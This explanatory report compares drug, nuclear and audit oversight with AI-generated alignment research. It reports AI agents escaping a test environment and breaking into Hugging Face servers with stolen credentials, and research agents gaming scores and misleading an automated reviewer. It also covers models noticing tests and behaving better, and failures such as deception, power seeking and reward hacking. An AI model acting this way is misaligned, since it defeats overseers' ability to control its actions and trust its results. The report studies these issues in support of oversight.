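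Auditors who expose a client's fraud are more likely to lose that client than auditors who don't, and the study found no significant evidence that new clients make up for the loss. By contrast, journalists who break a story about a fraud are more likely to find a better job.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress tried to protect employees from retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the law changed how often employees exposed fraud, but their data end in 2004, so it had little time to work. Still, the contrast with healthcare suggests that employees respond more to a large reward than to a promise that they can keep their jobs.

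### What happens after the tip

Japan's law on regulating reactors includes a system for reporting violations to the NRA. In the Hamaoka case, the agency kept the matter secret to protect its informant, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026). The NRA publishes almost all of its dealings with power companies, but it withheld these until January 2026, eleven months after the tip. Publishing them earlier might have allowed Chubu to identify the informant. The delay did little harm because the plant was already shut. At an operating reactor, the NRA would have had to weigh the informant's safety against that of people living nearby.

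Whistleblowers also need an agency that will follow up their tips, even when its own staff are at fault. The NRC has an independent inspector general to investigate the agency's failures, but in 2011 two former members of that office accused it of avoiding such investigations, according to Scientific American's *Whistleblowers Say Nuclear Regulatory Commission Watchdog Is Losing Its Bite*.

One of them, George Mulley, had been its chief investigator. His last case concerned the Byron plant in Illinois, where in October 2007 a worker cleaning rust off a large cooling-water pipe with a wire brush tore through the metal. The pipe's wall was originally three-eighths of an inch thick. As it corroded, the plant's engineers kept lowering the minimum thickness they would accept, eventually to three-hundredths of an inch. Mulley's team found no record of NRC inspectors examining this piping between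 2000 and 2007. They also found that the NRC had known about a similar break at a Spanish plant but had never told its inspectors in the field.

Mulley submitted his report in 2009. The inspector general's office issued a rewritten version in September 2010. The facts were similar, but in the new version the office blamed the licensee, Exelon, for the inspectors' failure to notice the problem, and left out the Spanish plant. The office restricted it to internal use, although reports of this kind normally go to Congress and the public. A reporter got a copy through a freedom of information request.

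The two former employees also said the office had dropped an inquiry into whether the NRC used an outdated method to predict the damage from an aircraft crash. The inquiry had begun with a tip in 2007. The NRC said it had thoroughly checked the method.

The assistant inspector general, Joseph McMillan, defended the office's work in both cases and described the Byron matter as a disagreement. The differences between the two versions are on record, and all of them made the NRC look better, though an editor can have good reasons to change a draft and Mulley was obviously attached to his own. The office was harsher about Maine Yankee in the 1990s and, later, about Indian Point. The NRC improved its inspection procedures after its own review of the Byron incident, so the softer report did not prevent every reform.

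### Staff at AI companies

In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation. According to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, they said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

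By 2026 AI companies had promised to give more outsiders access. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI allowed two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its internal records of the incident. In September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

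Two days later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, according to the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI publicly defended the firings on October 9, saying that the researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story.

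The researchers dispute this. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives each of their accounts:

- Korbak was the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.
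- Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to the inbox for her work, and the IT department had not removed it when she asked. Koch reports that she opened the message by accident and told the company within minutes.

OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, a private messaging app. One of OpenAI's engineers had recently been arrested on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room, which gave the company cause to worry about secrecy. According to a letter from 20 Democratic members of Congress, described in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and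 ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood.

Disappearing messages would help someone leak secrets, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has published no evidence of what the three supposedly shared, and the three have an obvious interest in denying it. The dismissals could therefore have been a legitimate response to a leak or a punishment for helping evaluators too much.

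Either way, the case differs from a tip to the SEC. The members of Congress called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say they did not disclose anything confidential, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. A rule that protects people who report violations might not help an employee fired over routine answers to an evaluator's questions. METR is also a private group that OpenAI had invited, so the company could decide what its staff could tell METR. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, takes the firings as a sign that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

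The researchers warned that the firings had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking openly. Internal warnings had failed at least once before, according to the letter from Congress, which cites the *New York Times*. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

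The letter, dated October 29, asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. It also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by November 13. An outsider with access to the messages and OpenAI's policies could probably settle much of the dispute, unless the relevant messages have already disappeared.

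## Do deadlines, fees and political pressure change what reviewers find?

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications, and in return the agency has committed to deadlines. It usually aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For most new drugs, these periods now start after a 60-day check that the application is complete. No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, but it usually does. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadlines don't explain the whole drop, because the fees also paid for extra reviewers.

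### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before each deadline. They then compared the number of later safety problems in drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with the number in drugs approved at other times.

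| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the deadline drugs. The intervals are very wide because few drugs have such serious problems.

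The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in its drug centre, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). If so, the comparison group of drugs approved at other times is small and may be unusual. In a letter to the journal, Carpenter admitted errors but said that the FDA's records had errors too and that his conclusion still held. In the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had a severe safety problem (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying three or four would noticeably change the result.

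The study could mislead even with perfect data, because reviewers can approve an easy application early, while a difficult one is more likely to run up against the deadline. Drugs approved at the last minute might therefore cause more harm later even if the deadline did not affect how carefully reviewers examined them. Carpenter and other colleagues published a follow-up in 2012, but Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that it left out obvious confounding variables and still contained clear errors.

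In a 2021 paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li looked at dates unrelated to any particular application. They found that in several countries, drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious side effects. This makes it more plausible that hurrying affects what reviewers find, although officials may also choose which applications to finish before a holiday.

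Deadlines clearly affect when the FDA makes its decisions. Some evidence suggests that they also make approved drugs less safe, but that evidence is disputed, and nobody has tested the effect by assigning deadlines at random.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment on how auditors are paid. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings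 were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, when repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference did not come only from better auditors joining. The factories then reduced their pollution, mainly at the dirtiest sites.

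The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat checks. The auditors were also reporting a quantity that someone else could measure again. An auditor's estimate of a bank's future loan losses is harder to check, and central payment might do less to improve it. Still, the old Gujarat system resembles the company audit, in which the client's board chooses and pays the auditor.

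### Paying a reviewer without choosing one

The FDA and the NRC also get their funding largely from the companies they regulate. In fiscal 2026, a sponsor paid about $4.7 million for the FDA to review an application with clinical data, and industry fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs. But the sponsor can't pick its reviewers or take its application to a more lenient agency in the United States, and it pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug. FDA reviewers therefore don't face the strongest pressure on the auditors in Gujarat, who could lose a client by reporting honestly.

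The industry has more influence as a group. Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the programme's goals, including the deadlines, with drug companies. Fees can also affect what the agency works on. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend them on reviewing new drugs but not on looking for harm from drugs already on sale.

The NRC must recover almost all of its budget, excluding some activities, from industry. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the amount to be recovered at $818.8 million. About $188 million of this comes from charges for particular work, such as reviewing an application, at up to $337 an hour. The rest comes from annual fees on licensees.

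Applicants pay the NRC by the hour, so they have a good reason to want a short review. The NRC has little reason to prolong it, because when reviewers bill fewer hours, the agency raises its annual fees and collects the same total. President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025, accused the NRC of "prolonged timelines that maximize fees". A slow agency could perhaps persuade Congress that it needs a larger budget, but that is a weaker incentive than the order implies.

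### Time limits at the NRC

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), required the NRC to set fixed deadlines of at most 18 months for deciding whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and at most one year for deciding whether an existing reactor may keep running. The NRC may extend a deadline only if the applicant is at fault. The order also required the NRC to enforce the deadlines by capping its hourly fees, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 23, 2026.

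In March 2026, NRC officials said they were on track to meet the deadline in Executive Order 14300 (Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By May, the chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some rules would be late. The agency normally completes three to six rules a year, each taking five to seven years, and it was now working on 33 at once (Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*). On September 1, a schedule compiled by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed 28 rules under the order, 15 of which the NRC expected to finish in 2027.

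The caps on charges apply to applications the NRC has accepted for review since October 1, 2026. The agency left the fixed deadlines to a later rule. At $337 an hour, a cap of $3.37 million would pay for 10,000 hours of review. Suppose that after 9,500 hours a reviewer thinks of a new way for an accident to develop, as happened with the boron in NuScale's cooling water. The NRC may be able to raise the cap if a diligent applicant could have avoided the problem, but not if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the question. If it can't raise the cap, the NRC says it would finish the review without charging the extra cost to applicants or licensees, and it doesn't expect this to happen often enough to matter. A reviewer with 500 paid hours left might still decide not to raise the question. There is no evidence on this yet, because the caps are only two months old.

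The NRC has also finished two rules that affect how it handles evidence. One lets companies use tests and analyses from reactors built under the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The 2025 order had told the NRC not to revisit risks that those departments had already addressed. But applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design or site that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

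The other rule concerns hearings in which opponents can challenge a licence application. These often took years, but Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should now take about a year. Hearings will begin soon after the NRC accepts that there is an issue to argue about, rather than after its staff finish their technical review. Opponents may therefore have to argue before they know what the staff concluded.

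Reviews have already become faster. The NRC renewed 18 operating licences in the year after the order, and reviewed the Robinson plant in South Carolina in less than 12 months, a record for a second renewal. It saved some time by writing shorter environmental assessments, which the public can't comment on in draft. Nieh told reporters, "We are not rushing our work," and said that much of the technical basis for the new rules was more than a decade old. Nobody can yet tell whether the faster reviews missed anything, and for a reactor it may take decades to find out.

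### Staff cuts and reorganisations

The NRC expected to have about 121 fewer full-time staff working directly on its mission in fiscal 2026, mostly because people accepted the government's offer to resign with several months' pay or left for other reasons. A small part of the drop comes from a change in how the agency counts international work. At about 1,481 hours of mission work per employee each year, the total drop is roughly 179,000 hours. The agency's budget rose by $27.4 million over the same period, partly to license advanced reactors, for which it has created a separate office. The NRC may have more capacity for new designs and less for other work.

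The FDA's cuts were larger. In March 2025, its parent department, HHS, announced that the agency would lose about 3,500 jobs, but said the cuts would not affect reviewers or inspectors. HHS laid off their support staff, such as those who managed reviews, wrote policy or booked inspectors' travel. The FDA's drug centre also had five heads in 2025, including acting ones.

Many people predicted missed deadlines and weaker reviews, and some delays followed. The FDA told KalVista, a small drug company, that it would miss a June 2025 deadline because of a heavy workload and limited resources, and approved the company's drug about two weeks late. But the drug centre still approved 46 novel drugs that year, compared with 50 in 2024. The prediction that overworked reviewers will miss more dangers is reasonable but untested, because a drug's rarer harms usually emerge only after years of use. The FDA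 also gets less outside advice, since it now holds far fewer advisory committee meetings.

The agency has set itself tighter deadlines. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that promise a decision in one to two months for products that serve national priorities, such as making drugs in the United States or selling them more cheaply. If hurrying harms reviews, the effect should be easier to detect with these deadlines than with a ten-month goal. The vouchers also let political leaders decide whose application goes first.

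### When officials overrule their reviewers

Political pressure has changed FDA decisions in both directions. In December 2003, advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour of selling Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, without a prescription, and FDA reviewers agreed. Senior officials rejected the change in May 2004. GAO later found that the directors who would normally have signed the rejection disagreed with it and did not sign it. In 2009 a federal judge ruled that the agency had acted under political pressure.

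FDA reviewers repeatedly concluded that Menaflex, a knee implant, should not go on sale, but the agency cleared it in December 2008 after members of Congress from New Jersey, where its maker was based, pressed for its approval. An internal FDA inquiry acknowledged the pressure in 2009, and in 2010 the agency said the clearance had been a mistake.

In both cases, the reviewers kept their findings, but their managers overruled them. Investigators could establish this because the reviewers had written down their conclusions before the decision. Pressure that keeps a reviewer from recording a doubt would be much harder to detect.

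President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. Hanson said the president had given no cause. The dismissal may make the remaining commissioners more reluctant to refuse a licence, but no public record shows that it has changed the outcome of a review.

### The cost of waiting

A slow review can also kill people. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fee programme was worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs submitted under the programme and later withdrawn for safety at no more than 56,000 years. The benefit is an economic gain converted into life-years, so it depends heavily on how the researchers valued the drugs. But they chose assumptions that exaggerated the harm, and the benefit was still at least twice as large.

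A rough estimate of the harm from delaying a reactor can start from deaths caused by air pollution. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson calculated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 24.5 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity, and from gas plants about 2.8. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so each year of delay would cause almost 200 deaths if the reactor would have replaced coal, and about 20 if gas. The lower figure is probably closer for the United States today. Neither estimate includes the effects of climate change.

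It is less clear how much of the delay the NRC caused. The 2025 order states that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. But the NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, and their owners finished only those two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, more than a decade after getting the licences. High costs and cheap gas stopped most of the others. Strict licensing may also have discouraged some companies from applying, but there is no way to count them.

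Regulators still have more to fear from a bad approval than from a slow one. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner in 1974, complained that Congress had held countless hearings on drugs the agency had approved, but that he could find none on its failure to approve a drug. A patient injured by a drug can name it and may have a lawyer, while the family of someone who died while a drug was under review may never learn that it would have helped.

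The imbalance is smaller when patients know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and later that month the agency issued rules, already in preparation, to speed up treatments for life-threatening diseases. Alzheimer's patients and their families similarly pressed for aducanumab. Nobody can identify the people who die because a gas plant is running instead of a reactor, so the demand for faster nuclear licensing has come mainly from companies and politicians.

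## How does AI-generated alignment research differ from the evidence these regulators review?

AI agents now do some of the research meant to make AI safe at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An agent is an AI model that can use tools to search the web, write code and run experiments by itself. Anthropic published two reports on this work in 2026. In both projects the agents proposed methods, tested them and recorded the results, while people chose the problem and decided how to score it.

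### Two experiments at Anthropic

People may one day have to train AI models that are more capable than they are. The first experiment, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), imitated this with two small models. The weaker model, the teacher, labelled examples, often wrongly, and the stronger one learned from those labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the stronger model would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. A method that gets the stronger model to 65% with only the teacher's labels recovers a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25.

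Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times, so part of the 0.97 may come from picking lucky results. A blog post, *takes on automating alignment*, suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but the agents' main advantage is that they can run experiments cheaply.

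The best method also worked on new types of problem, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, suspect that they applied the method badly, but they warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. Anthropic deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score and says that most alignment problems are less neat.

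The August project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, was broader. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small, openly available models. For each kind, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Each method they tried got about 30 minutes of training on one specialised chip.

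| Alignment failure | What the model does | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
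| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is reading | 79% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |

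The last column, from Chen and colleagues, shows how far the best method moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one. It is a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%.

These are scores on the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve, so the tests on other material are better evidence. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks were closely related to the ones the agents had used. For example, the withheld test for power seeking used different games from the same collection. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers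 inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have.

Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the response. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure. This is probably the cleanest test, because Chen and colleagues had not used Petri to choose the methods.

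For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight paid hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85%. This exaggerates the agents' lead because it compares typical human ideas with the agents' best ones. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage on deception at 20% when the best human idea is compared with the agents' best method.

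The researchers also had no chance to test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison. They put the cost of the agents at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

The check for side effects was fairly weak. A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but the samples were so small that a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. A drug trial too small to detect a side effect has the same weakness.

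Chen and colleagues also note that benchmarks and Petri only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They add that the methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured, and that the project provides little evidence about research whose success is hard to measure.

A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 research runs (2.4%) for cheating, which included resubmitting unchanged work in the hope of scoring higher by chance, imitating the benchmarks in training data, and misleading the automated reviewer. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these runs. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

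### Why the research could mislead without cheating

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong case for a model's safety even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. Its four authors all work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe. The plan's final product is an estimate of how likely the new model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals.

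Their argument starts with tasks that have no clear standard of success. Experts can agree on whether a program runs, but they may disagree about what an experiment on a small model implies for a large one. Human judgement is also systematically wrong on some of these questions. If people train agents by rewarding work that looks right, the agents learn to produce such work, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

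Other fields often correct such mistakes through trial and error. Physicists believed for decades in an invisible substance that carried light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment research, the equivalent experiment could be releasing a dangerous model and learning that the safety case was wrong. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off, because the most direct feedback about a model is often the least safe to collect.

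Errors may also be correlated across studies. Agents that share a model and training may make the same mistake in many studies, and human reviewers may miss it because they share the same blind spot. Even individually sound studies can together lead to an overconfident conclusion. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten studies each find a model safe, and each would wrongly do so 20% of the time if the model were dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong about a dangerous model is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all wrongly find the model safe if it were, the chance is at least 1 in 20.

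Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents will make the problem worse, because they have more in common with each other, produce far more work and make mistakes that people don't expect. The agents may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

Anthropic's August project had some of this overlap. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and scored the Petri audits of the small models. The NRC has a similar difficulty when it checks a company's calculation with a computer code from the same family. Fixed rules scored some of the project's benchmarks, which limits the effect of any blind spot the Claude models share.

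### How far measurable tasks avoid the problem

Chen and colleagues answer part of the argument by choosing problems on which they can test a method with a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. An agent can't raise its score on a fixed benchmark by being persuasive. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had argued that many areas of alignment research can already be measured this way. He also suggested that agents could repeat the most interesting results many times, and that people could write detailed scoring rules for problems without a natural measure.

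Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the AI Security Institute paper, objected in a comment on Leike's post that judgement can't be separated from the rest of the work. An agent writing code for a well-defined experiment still decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody can check every such choice. Leike replied that most of these choices matter little and that, for some time, people will still check the important results. They disagree mainly about whether those checks would catch an error that runs through the whole project.

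In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks people can judge experimental alignment research fairly well, as they do other science. He expects more trouble with conceptual work, where the main test is whether people find an argument convincing. He suggests that AI agents that are good at experiments could help by testing ways to evaluate conceptual work.

Some important tasks remain hard to measure, such as deciding whether a benchmark reflects the danger it is supposed to represent, combining many related results into one judgement about a model, and choosing which problems to study. Chen and colleagues point out that a new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to improve. Leike wrote that Anthropic had made little progress on hard tasks that lack clear standards, despite working on them for much of 2025.

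### Comparison with the other three fields

| | Drug trial | Reactor analysis | Company accounts | AI-generated alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed endpoint | Usually settled with the FDA beforehand | Limits set by regulation | Accounting rules that leave room for judgement | Benchmarks that the researchers choose |
| Validated theory | Partial, but random assignment reduces the need for it | Strong within the range of past experiments | Strong for bookkeeping, weak for forecasts | Little that predicts how a larger model will behave |
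| Independent outside records | Hospital charts, laboratory logs | Test facilities and the plant itself | Banks, customers and suppliers | Few |
| Volume | Often one or two pivotal trials | One method may cover many plants | One set of accounts a year, from up to millions of entries | 1,601 research runs in one project |
| Cost of repeating the work | $30 million to $150 million for a pivotal trial | Low for a calculation, high for an experiment | Low for checking a bank balance, high for a full audit | Low for small models, high for large ones |
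| Can the thing tested recognise the test? | Patients sometimes guess their treatment | Equipment can't, but staff can | Managers know that auditors are coming | Sometimes |

A serious weakness of alignment research is that it measures a substitute, such as a benchmark score, for the outcome people care about. Cancer trials do the same when they measure tumour shrinkage, but a drug company can check the real outcome after approval. A developer can't safely release a powerful model to find out whether it will do serious harm.

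A good theory would make the substitute more trustworthy. Engineers can apply results from a test facility to a full-size reactor because they understand much of the physics. No comparable theory shows whether training that makes a small model more honest will work on a much larger one. Anthropic, for example, tried to reproduce the April result on Claude Sonnet 4 and failed.

An auditor can check a company's cash balance with its bank, but someone who doubts a developer's account of its latest model usually has nobody else to ask, because the developer holds the model and the records, apart from what it shows to outside evaluators such as METR. The August experiments on small models are an exception, because they used public benchmarks and openly available models, and Anthropic released the code. But Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This closed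 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. Outsiders can't repeat that work because they don't have the early version.

The difference in the last row of the table has the least precedent. An AI model may notice signs of a test and behave better than it otherwise would, whereas a fuel rod gets equally hot whether or not anyone is measuring it. The AI agents running the test can accidentally reveal it to the model. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it, a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make.

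According to Leike, Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests. After Anthropic removed that data, the model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. If it had been behaving well only because it noticed the tests, it should have misbehaved more. Leike's best guess was that noticing tests had some effect, but a small one compared with the progress in alignment. He was judging models from 2025 and said he couldn't speak for other companies' models.

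### What is easier to check

AI research also has advantages for a reviewer. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents recorded every failed attempt by default, whereas human researchers usually publish only what worked. With such a log, a reviewer would have seen the discarded simulations at Hamaoka. In the August project, each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and the system locked the description. The FDA similarly expects a sponsor to settle its analysis in advance.

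Many experiments need so little computing that a reviewer could repeat them. A reviewer could pick 59 of the August runs at random and redo the training in about 30 hours on one chip, plus scoring time. If all 59 matched the reported results, the reviewer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the runs would fail to reproduce. No drug regulator could repeat trials on that scale. People can also still understand the agents' methods. Wen and colleagues spent far less time verifying the methods than inventing them would have taken.

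Repeating an experiment won't reveal a flaw in the benchmark, because the flaw will affect the new result too. Complete logs also help less if nobody can read them all. Reading the logs of all 1,601 runs, at an hour each, would take one person most of a year, which is why Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. Chen and colleagues expect that studying these failures will take many long runs, which would make both the research and any attempt to repeat it more expensive.

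### AI in drug, nuclear and audit reviews

The nearest precedents are regulators and companies using AI to prepare or review ordinary submissions. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes Elsa, a language model that the FDA introduced across the agency under Marty Makary. Elsa helps staff with supporting tasks such as writing and summarising reports. In December 2025 the FDA announced plans to use AI agents in reviews before approval, inspections and office work. The number of AI uses the agency reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025.

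Makary and the FDA's chief AI officer have since left, but the acting commissioner said in July 2026 that AI remained a top priority. RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* reports that the agency has appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI. Med Device Online's *Use Of AI In FDA Inspection Activities* reports that the FDA already uses AI to examine clinical study data and applications, and before and during some inspections.

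Manufacturers and researchers are also using AI more to develop drugs and medical devices (FDA, 2026). FDA officials said at an industry conference that more submissions now combine AI with real-world evidence, according to RAPS's *DIA*.

If Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, leaves a side effect out of a summary, the reviewer can still find it in the patient data, which Elsa did not produce. In alignment research, AI agents may design an experiment on another AI model, produce the data and write the summary. A reviewer who distrusts the summary may therefore also have reason to distrust the data.

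In nuclear licensing, NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application, and the NRC sent it about 4,000 requests for more information. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at two US national laboratories, proposes that AI agents handle much of the exchange between applicants and the NRC. An applicant's agents would draft answers to questions from the NRC's agents and put them in a permanent shared record, while people would still make the decisions that matter most for safety.

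Dave and colleagues built a working pilot and estimate that their system would cut a typical review from 42 months to 15, and its cost from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million. These projections don't show whether the agents would generate good questions. The most useful question in a review may be one that nobody expected, such as what would happen to the boron in NuScale's cooling water. If the applicant and the NRC used the same AI model, both might overlook the same accident.

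Audit firms such as EY have also begun to use generative AI, but too recently for the PCAOB's published inspections to show how well it works. An auditor could use it to read every invoice instead of a sample, but would still need outside evidence that the invoices were real.

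## Which features of the three systems would carry over to AI-generated alignment research?

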